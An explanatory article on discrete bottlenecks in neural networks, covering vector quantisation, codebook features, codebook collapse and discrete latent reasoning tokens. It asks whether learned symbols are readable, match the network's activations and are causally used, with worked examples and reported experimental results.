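# Discrete bottleneck tokens: whether a network's learned symbols show the computation it performs

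## What a discrete bottleneck is, and three claims made about its tokens

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where the computation must pass through a choice from a finite set of symbols. Elsewhere, neural networks compute with long lists of numbers that can take almost any value, which people find hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore train networks to pass part of their work through a small set of learned symbols, hoping that people can read the symbols as intermediate steps. That hope combines several claims about the symbols, and some can be true while others are false. For example, a network can produce a correct, readable symbol for every problem and still compute its answers without using the symbols.

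### Hidden states, tokens and reasoning

Most of the networks discussed here are language models built on the transformer, a design that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer for one position in the text is called a hidden state, or activation.

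A typical layer has two parts: attention heads and a feedforward block, usually called an MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

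Language models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. This takes time because the model runs its layers again for every token, and many current reasoning models write thousands of tokens per query (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). Latent reasoning saves some of that time by carrying the intermediate steps in vectors or special symbols instead of words. In Coconut, a much-studied system of this kind, the model's final hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next without being converted into a word.

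*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives two reasons why such states are hard to read. Many pieces of information share the same vector, so a single number in it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The numbers are also continuous, so features are present to varying degrees and never fully off. A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them, which researchers call superposition. One of the small models that Tamkin and colleagues trained had 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but its task required telling apart 686 combinations of state and digit.

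### The bottleneck and its capacity

In the simplest discrete bottleneck, the network compares a hidden state h with a codebook, a finite list of K vectors that it has learned in training. It picks the closest entry, or code, and passes that vector on in place of h. Any part of the network that has no other access to h now receives only the identity s of the chosen code. This puts a ceiling on the information that gets through:

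I(h; s) ≤ H(s) ≤ log₂ K

Here I is mutual information, how much s reveals about h, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable s is. A choice among K symbols therefore carries at most log₂ K bits, and reaches that limit only if all K symbols occur equally often. A string of m symbols carries at most m log₂ K bits.

Some bottlenecks pass on the sum of several codes. If a network picks k codes out of C and their order does not matter, the sum can carry at most log₂ (C choose k) bits, the logarithm of the number of possible selections. Tamkin and colleagues calculated this limit for a codebook of 10,000 entries, rounding up to whole bits. They got 14 bits for one code, 91 for eight, and 804 for a hundred. An ordinary hidden state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits.

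These figures limit what the symbol's identity can carry, but not what the network as a whole can carry, because information may reach the output through a bypass, which is any route that avoids the symbol's identity. Transformers have several bypasses, including the residual stream, which can carry information past a bottleneck inside a layer, and attention, which gives the position where the answer appears direct access to the original question.

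### Inside the layers, or in the written sequence

Researchers put discrete bottlenecks in two places. Tamkin and colleagues put them inside the network, on the output of the attention heads or the MLP blocks, just before that output joins the residual stream, which stays continuous. Someone inspecting such a model sees which codes are active at each layer and position, alongside the text the model is processing.

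The alternative is to put the symbols in the sequence that the model writes before it answers. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave a language model a reserved vocabulary of new tokens with no prior meaning and trained it to write a short string of them instead of reasoning in English. In their example, a problem about a car's round trip, the verbal solution takes eight steps of algebra, and the abstract one is a string of about a dozen tokens with names such as C, AE and BB. Ordinary chain of thought also uses a finite vocabulary, but its symbols already have meanings in human language, whereas any meaning a latent token has comes entirely from training.

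Discrete latent tokens are appealing partly because they shorten reasoning. Ramji and colleagues report using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with performance comparable to verbal reasoning on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering. Continuous latent reasoning offers similar reductions, but it leaves behind only vectors, which has led to calls to keep models reasoning in words so that people can monitor them. Discrete latent tokens seem to offer both a shorter sequence and a record that people can inspect. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly claim that each token in their system, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), corresponds to an interpretable unit of meaning.

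### Readable, matching, causally used

Someone who describes a latent token as a reasoning step may have any of three claims in mind.

A token is readable if a person or a decoding program can assign it a meaning that holds on new inputs. For example, if someone studies a set of problems and concludes that code 41 means division, the code is readable if it also appears whenever a new problem involves division.

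A token matches the network's activations if the state it names is present in the hidden states at a specified place. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about that property.

A token is causally used if changing it, with the input held fixed, changes the output in the way its meaning predicts. Only this claim concerns what the rest of the network does with the token, and testing it requires an intervention.

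### A model that adds three numbers

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model receives three digits x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. It writes one symbol for the partial sum x + y and then gives the total. Since x + y runs from 0 to 18, the model needs 19 symbols, and each carries at most log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. For simplicity, the symbols are the numerals 0 to 18.

In version A, the part of the model that produces the answer receives the symbol and z, and adds them. In version B, that part adds x, y and z directly from the input. A separate branch computes x + y and writes the correct symbol, but nothing later in the model uses it.

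Given 3, 4 and 5, both versions write 7 and answer 12. They produce the same symbol and the same total on each of the 1,000 possible inputs, and all of these are correct, so no statistical analysis of the records could favour A over B. The correct symbols show that some part of the model can add x and y, but they are not evidence of where the answer came from.

We could not tell the two versions apart from the model's mistakes either. Wrong symbols would tend to come with wrong totals in version A, but they could in version B too, because misreading x at the start would make both the symbol and the total wrong.

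Now let an experimenter leave the input alone and overwrite the symbol 7 with 9 before the model answers.

| | Symbol written | Answer | Answer after changing the symbol to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Version B | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Version A adds 9 to 5. Version B's answer doesn't change, and wouldn't change with any of the other 17 wrong symbols. The size of the change also matters. Given the symbol's meaning, the answer should rise by exactly 2, and in version A it does. If the experimenter had put in a meaningless symbol and the answer had turned to nonsense, that would have shown only that the model needs something familiar in that position. The replacement must also differ in meaning from the original. A symbol taken from another problem at random will stand for the same partial sum about 7% of the time, and then neither version's answer changes.

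A real network might do both, using its symbol for hard sums and the input directly for easy ones. The test then gives the proportion of answers that follow the symbol.

### Why none of the claims implies the next

The same sum can show why a readable symbol need not match the state from which the model computes its answer. Suppose that in version B, a single unit on the route to the answer holds only the total. No probe of that unit could recover the partial sum of 7, because a total of 12 is compatible with ten partial sums, from 3 to 12. The model does represent the 7, but on the branch that writes the symbol. A claim that a symbol matches the model's state therefore means little unless it specifies the layer and position.

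The symbol can also misrepresent the order of the steps. A network might add y and z first and then x, but a symbol for x + y would still be correct arithmetic on every problem. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers such possibilities in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of adding three numbers from 1 to 10. It distinguishes five states a layer might be in, which only measurements inside the network can tell apart: nothing summed yet, any one of the three pairs summed, or all three numbers summed.

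A symbol can also match an activation that the network does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. Given 3, 4 and 5, the units hold 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe on the unit for i + j recovers the partial sum on every input, but overwriting that unit does not change the output, because the network multiplies it by zero. Attaching a symbol-writer to that unit gives version B, a readable symbol that matches an activation exactly but does not affect the answer.

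DLR, the system whose tokens Chang and colleagues called interpretable, appears to be a trained counterpart of version B. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that intermediate reasoning could be recovered from DLR's codes, but that the answers hardly depended on them. Accuracy was 0.53 with the model's own codes, 0.53 with codes from other problems, and 0.51 with the codes deleted. It fell to 0.01 when Wei and colleagues kept the codes but hid the question from the part of the model that gives the answer. They were proposing a rival method and tested only one version of DLR, so the result does not extend to discrete codes in general. Some individual answers could also have changed without much effect on average accuracy. But if the model had computed its answers from the codes, deleting them would have lowered accuracy much more.

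The other system tested, which used continuous latent vectors, failed differently. Deleting its vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from unrelated problems left accuracy at 0.42. The answers depended on having plausible vectors in those positions and hardly at all on which problem the vectors came from, so the drop after deletion did not show that the vectors carried the reasoning.

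The three properties can also occur together. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small network on sequences from a simple state machine and found codes that reliably marked particular states. They note that this association is not itself causal evidence, so they also replaced the active codes with those of a different state, a test that DLR's codes failed. Here the network's predictions moved towards the ones appropriate to the new state.

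## How a continuous state is turned into a symbol

Most discrete bottlenecks use the nearest-code rule described above, called vector quantisation. Engineers had long used it to compress signals before *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) made it a trainable part of a neural network. The paper's model, the VQ-VAE, is an autoencoder. An encoder network turns an image or a recording into a smaller set of vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest code, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the original from the codes. In one experiment, the model reduced an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 symbols, each chosen from 512 codes, which takes about 43 times fewer bits.

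### Choosing the nearest code

In a VQ-VAE, the encoder computes a vector z, and the decoder receives e_k, the closest to z of the codes e₁, …, e_K.

Take vectors of two numbers, a codebook of four codes, and an encoder output of z = (1.4, 1.2).

| Code | Position | Squared distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.45 |
| 2 | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.40 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 0.5) | 6.25 |
| 4 | (0.0, −1.5) | 9.25 |

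Code 2 is the closest, so the symbol is 2 and the decoder receives (2.0, 1.0). The squared distance of 0.40 is the quantisation error for this input, and its average over many inputs is the distortion.

Suppose another input gives (2.3, 0.4). Code 2 is again the closest, with an error of 0.45, so the decoder receives the same (2.0, 1.0). It can't distinguish the two inputs unless information about their difference reaches it through a bypass. The vector (1.1, 1.5) is much nearer to the first vector than (2.3, 0.4) is, but it goes to code 1. Each code covers a region of the space, called its cell, and a person reading the codes sees only which cell a vector fell in.

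### Training through a choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes how the loss, a measure of error, would change if each number in the network changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Choosing the nearest code breaks this calculation. A small change to z usually leaves it in the same cell, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. At the border between two cells, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. In both cases, the gradient provides no information about how to improve the encoder.

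The straight-through estimator gets round this by ignoring the choice when it computes gradients. Training works out the gradient at the decoder's input, e_k, and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output, z. Programmers usually write the quantised vector as

z + sg[e_k − z]

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, leaves a value as it is but makes training treat it as a constant. The expression equals e_k, but its derivative with respect to z is 1.

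The copied gradient is an approximation, because it is calculated at the code e_k rather than at the encoder's output z. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (Dieleman, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes such estimates as biased but effective. Their accuracy depends on the quantisation error, which is the distance between z and e_k. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the loss is smooth near z, the squared difference between the copied gradient and the gradient at z is at most proportional to the square of this distance.

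Since the copied gradient skips the codes, they need a loss of their own. The full VQ-VAE loss, with every term written as something to minimise, is

L = −log p(x | e_k) + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg[e_k]‖²

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the original input x a high probability. It trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The second term, the codebook loss, treats the encoder's output z as fixed and moves the chosen code towards it. The third, the commitment loss, treats the code as fixed and moves z towards it. Van den Oord and colleagues added this term because the encoder's outputs could otherwise keep growing if the codes learned more slowly than the encoder. They set its weight, β, to 0.25 and found that results hardly varied for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

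The commitment loss also affects how easily an input's symbol changes. Suppose the reconstruction gradient at (2.0, 1.0) is (0.5, −1.0), and one training step subtracts 0.4 times the gradient from z. (A real step changes the encoder's weights, which moves z.) With the reconstruction gradient alone, z moves from (1.4, 1.2) to (1.2, 1.6), which is closer to code 1, so the symbol changes. The commitment loss adds a gradient of 2 × 0.25 × (−0.6, 0.2) = (−0.3, 0.1). With both gradients, z then moves to (1.32, 1.56), and the symbol is still 2.

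Many systems replace the codebook loss with a running average, so that each code tracks the mean of the vectors recently assigned to it. Both versions approximate k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Stationarity* that if the encoder stays fixed and the updates shrink at a suitable rate, the codes settle at a local optimum of k-means, where each code is the average of the vectors assigned to it. A code is therefore the centre of a cluster of hidden states, but that cluster may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

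One could also train an ordinary network first and cluster its hidden states afterwards. Lu and colleagues point out that this would take less computation, and say they know of no study explaining why training through the quantiser should give better representations. The choice still matters for studying the network's computation, because a network whose states are clustered only after training never had to work from the symbols.

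### Other ways of making the choice

Several variants change how the model picks a symbol, and with it what a reader can infer from one.

When a network passes on the sum of the k most similar codes, as Tamkin and colleagues' models do, a single code no longer determines the vector that later layers receive. Four codes can form six pairs, and a reader who knows what each code does alone may still not know what a pair does. Tamkin and colleagues also measure similarity by the angle between vectors rather than the distance, so the choice of codes does not reflect the length of the original vector.

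Product quantisation cuts the vector into blocks and gives each block its own small codebook. Two codebooks of 256 entries each provide 65,536 combinations while storing only 512 codes. Each block produces one symbol, but these symbols may not correspond to separate features, because the blocks are fixed ranges of positions in the vector and a feature may be spread across several of them.

The division also reduces accuracy. If two-number vectors are spread evenly along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), four freely placed codes can sit along the line, for a distortion of about 0.04. If each number instead has its own codebook of two values, the four combinations form a square, two of its corners are never the nearest code, and the distortion is about 0.17. Fang and colleagues prove that the best possible distortion is never higher for freely placed codes than for a product of codebooks,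 and that the gap can be large when the data lie on a line or some other low-dimensional surface.

Gumbel-softmax replaces the nearest-code rule with random sampling. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start with a network that gives a probability πᵢ for each symbol. Adding a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel, to each log πᵢ and taking the largest total selects each symbol with exactly its stated probability. Taking the largest has the same gradient problem as before, so during training they use a smooth version with a temperature τ:

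yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.6. The second symbol has the largest total of log probability and random number. At temperature τ = 1 the output is about (0.36, 0.53, 0.06, 0.05), a blend of all four symbols, and at τ = 0.1 it is about (0.02, 0.98, 0, 0). Lower temperatures bring the output closer to a choice of one symbol but make the gradients noisier, so training usually starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

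While the output is still a blend, its exact proportions can carry continuous information that the name of the winning symbol does not show. Van den Oord and colleagues found this with a related method that softens the nearest-code choice. The decoder always inverted the softened version, so no quantisation took place. Jang and colleagues make the choice fully discrete when they evaluate a model. They also describe a straight-through variant that uses a discrete choice throughout training and the smooth version only for gradients. This stops the proportions from carrying extra information, but performance is somewhat worse. On a model of handwritten digits, the loss was 107.8 with the discrete version and 101.5 with the smooth one.

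Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) has no learned codebook. In *Finite Scalar Quantization*, Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) reduce the vector to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, squeeze each into a fixed range and round it to a whole number. Three numbers with three levels each give 27 possible codes. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding, and FSQ needs no codebook or commitment loss. With five levels per number, FSQ rounds 2 tanh(zᵢ), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector (1.4, 1.2) from the earlier example becomes (2, 2), while (2.3, 0.4) becomes (2, 1). Because FSQ codes lie on an ordered grid, a reader can tell that (2, 2) and (2, 1) are neighbours, which they couldn't tell from the labels "code 17" and "code 18", though being neighbours doesn't give either code a meaning.

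Stochastic quantisation adds random noise to the vector before looking for the nearest code. DLR, the system described in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, does this while building its codebook, to stabilise training and bring more codes into use. The vector (1.4, 1.2) lies about 0.29 from the border with code 1, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, the model will choose code 1 about one time in six. With such noise, a single symbol near a border is partly a matter of chance, and two different symbols do not prove that the underlying states differed.

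### Codebook collapse

A model may use only a few of the codes in its codebook, a problem called codebook collapse. Mentzer and colleagues trained an image model to estimate depth, using 4,096 codes and a standard procedure for reviving unused ones. The model used 99% of the codes. Without the procedure, it used only 0.78%, or about 32 codes, which reduces the capacity of each symbol from 12 bits to about 5.

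Codes die because training updates a code only when a vector is assigned to it. Each vector is assigned to its nearest code, so some codes may receive none. Code 4 in the example, at (0.0, −1.5), will stay there if the encoder never produces a vector nearby.

Recent papers give different explanations for codebook collapse. Lu and colleagues attribute it to movement of the encoder. Even if the codes start out well placed, a training step that adjusts the encoder for one image also moves the vectors for other images, because all images share the same encoder weights. The codes for those other images stay where they were. Some vectors drift into other cells, and the codes they leave behind may never be chosen again. On this account, larger training batches should help, since more codes receive an update at each step, and Lu and colleagues found that reconstructions did improve with batch size.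 *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) emphasises the starting positions of the codes. In its synthetic experiments, the usual methods avoided collapse only when the initial codebook roughly followed the distribution of the vectors. The two explanations are compatible, because a bad start and a moving encoder both leave codes where there are no vectors. But the importance of the starting positions makes it hard to accept Lu and colleagues' claim that encoder movement is the root cause of all collapse.

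The simplest measure of collapse is usage, the fraction of codes that appear at least once in a test set. It can be misleading because a rare code counts as much as a common one. Perplexity accounts for frequency. If code i appears with frequency pᵢ, the entropy of the codes is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the perplexity is 2^H, the number of equally common codes that would have the same entropy.

| Frequencies of four codes | Usage | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
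|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 100% | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 100% | 0.24 | 1.18 |

Every code in the last codebook is used, but each symbol carries about a quarter of a bit. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that unused codes and low perplexity are both associated with worse reconstructions.

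The oldest remedies either move a neglected code to the position of a recent encoder output or split a very common code in two and add noise to each half. Mentzer and colleagues switched off the splitting procedure. Looking up codes in a space with fewer dimensions and starting the codebook from a k-means clustering also help. Newer methods move unchosen codes along with the rest. Lu and colleagues propose one method that pulls every code towards the current vector, with nearby codes moving more, and another that passes the whole codebook through a small trainable network, so that a single update shifts all the codes. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) adds a loss that aligns the distribution of the codes with that of the vectors.

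High usage alone is not a sign of a good codebook. Lu and colleagues trained several quantisers on photographs of faces and scored the reconstructions with a measure for which lower is better. With 64 codes, one method used 66% of them and scored 24.4, while another used all of them and scored 159.2. Fang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, fitting 13 quantisers to the same frozen encoder with 65,536 possible codes each. Three of the results were:

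| Quantiser | Usage | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vector quantisation | 0.2% | 0.422 |
| Vector quantisation with running averages | 65.5% | 0.217 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 |

FSQ used every code but lost more information than a method that left a third of its codes unused. Across all 13 methods, distortion predicted the quality of the reconstructed images almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996), while code usage predicted it much less well (−0.54). However, the frozen encoder puts FSQ at a disadvantage. Mentzer and colleagues argue that FSQ's simple grid suffices because the encoder and decoder can adapt to it in training. When they trained whole systems, FSQ performed about as well as vector quantisation.

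The remedies bring more codes into use, but they can also make the codebook harder to read, and neither usage nor perplexity would reveal this. Splitting a common code produces two symbols for nearly the same thing. Matching the codes to the distribution of the vectors puts most codes where vectors are most common, so a frequent concept may end up with dozens of near-synonyms while several rare ones share a single code.

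### Why the losses guarantee neither meaning nor use

Reconstruction loss, quantisation error and perplexity do not depend on whether a code has a meaning that a person could state. Suppose an encoder has to convey two yes-or-no facts about a problem, A and B, with two binary symbols. It could use the first symbol for A and the second for B, or the first for A and the second for whether A and B have the same answer. The decoder can recover both facts under either scheme. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the symbols also have the same frequencies, and with the codes in the same positions the losses are identical. But under the second scheme, the second symbol agrees with B exactly half the time, as it would if the two were unrelated.

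Van den Oord and colleagues note that their codes could work like this, with the meaning of each depending on the ones before it. They trained a VQ-VAE on recorded speech, with no information about language, and then matched each of its 128 codes to the phoneme, or speech sound, that most often accompanied it. The codes predicted the correct phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a random code. They had clearly acquired some human meaning, probably because phonemes summarise speech efficiently. In images, Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that a given code stood for a fixed visual concept, with either FSQ or vector quantisation, though they describe their study as small. DLR's codes are more firmly connected to language, but this comes from an additional loss for reconstructing written reasoning from the codes.

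The codebook and commitment losses also don't ensure that later parts of a network use the symbol. They contain only z and e_k, so a network can reduce both to zero while its output ignores the code. In a basic VQ-VAE, the reconstruction loss prevents this because the decoder has no other input. A decoder with another source of information could still ignore the code. Van den Oord and colleagues tested such a decoder on images of virtual rooms. One VQ-VAE turned each image into a 21 by 21 grid of symbols, and a second compressed the grid to three symbols, or 27 bits. The second model's decoder predicted each symbol of the grid partly from the ones before it. Ordinary variational autoencoders often learn to ignore their compressed vectors in this setting, because their loss includes a penalty that grows with the information the vectors carry. The VQ-VAE still used its three codes, which were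 enough to preserve the layout of a room. Its penalty is constant, so training has no such reason to abandon the codes. The codes also remained useful because the decoder had no other information when it predicted the first symbol of the grid.

A language model that receives the question as input may need its symbols much less. If its answer does not depend on a code, the gradient of the answer loss at that code is zero, and the straight-through estimator copies this zero back to whatever produced the code. The answer loss then cannot make the code more useful. The codebook and commitment losses still move codes and vectors closer together, so the distortion can fall throughout training even though the symbols have no effect on the answer.

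## Codebooks inside a network's layers

A network can ignore a symbol when it can get the same information elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues make this harder by adding codebooks to attention heads and MLP blocks, which an ordinary transformer already depends on. A component with a codebook can add only a sum of codes to the residual stream, so later layers can get information from it only through those codes.

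### Building the codebooks into a transformer

Each of these components has its own codebook, usually of 10,000 codes. When the component produces an activation a, the model compares it with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The k codes most similar to the activation a become active, and the model passes on their sum in place of a.

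For the vector (1.4, 1.2) and the four codes in the earlier example, code 2 at (2.0, 1.0) has a similarity of 0.97 and code 1 at (0.5, 2.0) has 0.82. The other two have negative similarities. With k = 1, the model passes on code 2. With k = 2, it passes on the sum of codes 1 and 2, (2.5, 3.0), which is about twice as long as the original vector.

Since cosine similarity ignores length, nothing stops the codes from growing, and Tamkin and colleagues found that they often did, which made training unstable. They therefore add a reconstruction loss to the model's usual loss:

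L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg[a])

L_LM is the language-modelling loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. C(a) is the sum of the active codes, MSE is the mean squared error, and λ is set to 1. Because of the stop-gradient, the reconstruction loss updates only the codes, moving them towards the activations they replace. Tamkin and colleagues found this restriction important for preserving the model's abilities, so their loss has no counterpart to the commitment loss of a VQ-VAE. Unlike the codes in a VQ-VAE, the active codes also receive gradients from the language-modelling loss, which move them towards values that improve the model's predictions.

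Training starts from a model already trained without codebooks and adjusts all its weights along with the codes. On Wikipedia text, a model that started from random weights instead predicted 38.5% of tokens correctly, compared with 46.2% for one that started from a trained model.

### A task with known states

To test whether the codes correspond to the states of a computation, Tamkin and colleagues used a finite state machine, whose states they knew in advance. A finite state machine is an abstract device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This one had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state it could move, with equal probability, to any of ten others, which they chose at random when they built the machine. The network receives a run through states 18, 00 and 39 as the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It has to combine two digits to identify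 the state, recall which states can follow it, and predict the next digit.

They trained several transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer. The one they analysed had codebooks on every head and MLP block and used k = 1, so each component passed on a single code. In the last three MLP layers, they found "state codes" that each became active on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third MLP layer marked the 0 of state 40. They also found codes for a particular digit following a particular state.

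Most codes never appeared. The first MLP layer used 11 of its 10,000 codes, roughly one for each digit, and the later MLP layers used 1,027, 943 and 247. The unused codes may still have helped during training, because models that started with smaller codebooks were less accurate.

When a state code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, a measure called precision. For each code, Tamkin and colleagues then looked for the single neuron that best detected the same state, with its threshold set to catch the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. The best neurons had an average precision of 70.5%. Individual codes were therefore easier to read than individual neurons, but superposition spreads a state over many neurons, so a probe that combined all 128 might do as well as the code.

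Some codes were active for several states, especially in the later layers. States that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from identifying the current state to predicting what comes next. If so, a label such as "state 40 or state 73" would describe when a late code appears but not the information it passes to the rest of the network, which might be that the next digit is probably 5.

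Other codes had a clear pattern but no obvious use. Some attention heads had codes for all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Such a code might help a later layer identify the exact state, or it might be a by-product of training with no function. Tamkin and colleagues could find no pattern in some of the remaining codes.

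### Replacing the active codes

To test whether the network used the state codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and let the rest of the network recompute its prediction. They compared the result with the prediction appropriate to the new state, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

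JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled it so that the divergence before any replacement was 1.

Suppose the next digit is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in the original state, and equally likely to be 2 or 3 in the new state. The divergence between these distributions is 0.5. If the network predicts 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 after the replacement, its prediction has moved most of the way to the new state's distribution, with a remaining divergence of 0.054, or about 0.11 after rescaling.

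Replacing the state codes across the MLP layers moved the network's predictions almost entirely to those of the new state, on average over 500 random state transitions. Replacing the codes for a digit following a state had an even stronger effect. Replacing the code in a single MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention layers, had a much weaker effect.

This is probably because several MLP layers write the state into the residual stream. If an experimenter changes the code in one layer, the other layers still supply the original state. Someone who tested the layers one at a time might wrongly conclude that the codes hardly mattered. The state codes in this network are readable and causally used, but the causal claim holds for the codes of several layers together.

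### What the bottleneck costs

The network in this test was not very good at its task. When it generated sequences, it moved to a permitted state 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for a network without codebooks and 10% for random guessing. Other versions did better:

| Components with codebooks | Active codes per component (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.39% |
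| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 95.82% |

The codebooks also differ in size, from 2,000 to 20,000 codes, so k does not account for all of the improvement. With k = 128, the network nearly matches the original, but its bottleneck is much wider. Choosing 128 codes out of 20,000 can carry about 1,100 bits, more than half the capacity of the 128 numbers it replaces, at 16 bits each. A reader would also have to interpret 128 codes at once. With codebooks only on the attention heads, k = 1 barely reduces performance, but the MLP blocks, which carried most of the information about the state in the replacement test, keep their continuous outputs.

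Tamkin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. The larger of the two they studied had 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and they trained it on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset.

| Model | Loss | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
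| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks in 16 blocks, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% |

The researchers analysed the model with attention codebooks and k = 8, which predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codebooks also slow the model down. In tests, the 410-million-parameter model generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks and 4.6 with them, which rose to 7.2 with a faster method for finding the most similar codes.

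The drop in accuracy was smaller for a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Attention codebooks with k = 8 reduced accuracy from 59.27% to 57.91%, and MLP codebooks with k = 100 didn't reduce it.

Even in the 410-million-parameter model, much of the computation stays continuous. Because the codebooks are applied only to attention, information can bypass them through the MLP outputs, the residual stream and the weights that determine which positions each head attends to. The model has 384 codebooks, one for each of the 16 heads in its 24 layers, and each has eight active codes, which makes 3,072 codes to read for every token of text. The bottleneck at each head is narrow, since eight codes can carry at most 91 bits, compared with 1,024 for the head's original output of 64 numbers at 16 bits each. But the bottleneck for the model as a whole is quite wide, because the 384 codebooks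 together can carry about 35,000 bits per token.

### Reading and steering a language model

Some of the codes in the language models have clear meanings. In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for names starting with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. In the children's stories, they found codes for fire, fighting and negative emotions. A code is not always active on the word one would expect. For example, the fighting code could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. They suspect that the network stores information at nearby positions and retrieves it through attention, so a person looking for a concept at one position could miss it.

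These examples don't show how much of a codebook is readable. Most codes in the one-layer models were understandable, but many in the larger models were not. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work leaves open whether more human effort or better training methods would make those codes understandable. Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons as detectors of simple textual features, such as years beginning with 2, and the codes' average precision was over 30% higher. However, they had picked codes that looked interpretable and then written the text-matching rules to fit them, which favours the codes. They acknowledge this bias and partly offset it by comparing the codes with the best neuron in the whole network.

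To test whether the codes affected the model's output, they tried to steer it towards particular topics. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in some passage, and kept those that also appeared in other passages on the same topic. They then forced these codes to be active at every token while the model wrote. In the milder version of the test, a topic code replaced the least similar of a head's eight active codes. In the stronger version, eight copies of the topic code replaced all of them. For the Wikipedia model, the share of texts that mentioned the topic changed as follows:

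| Topic | Without steering | Least similar codes replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
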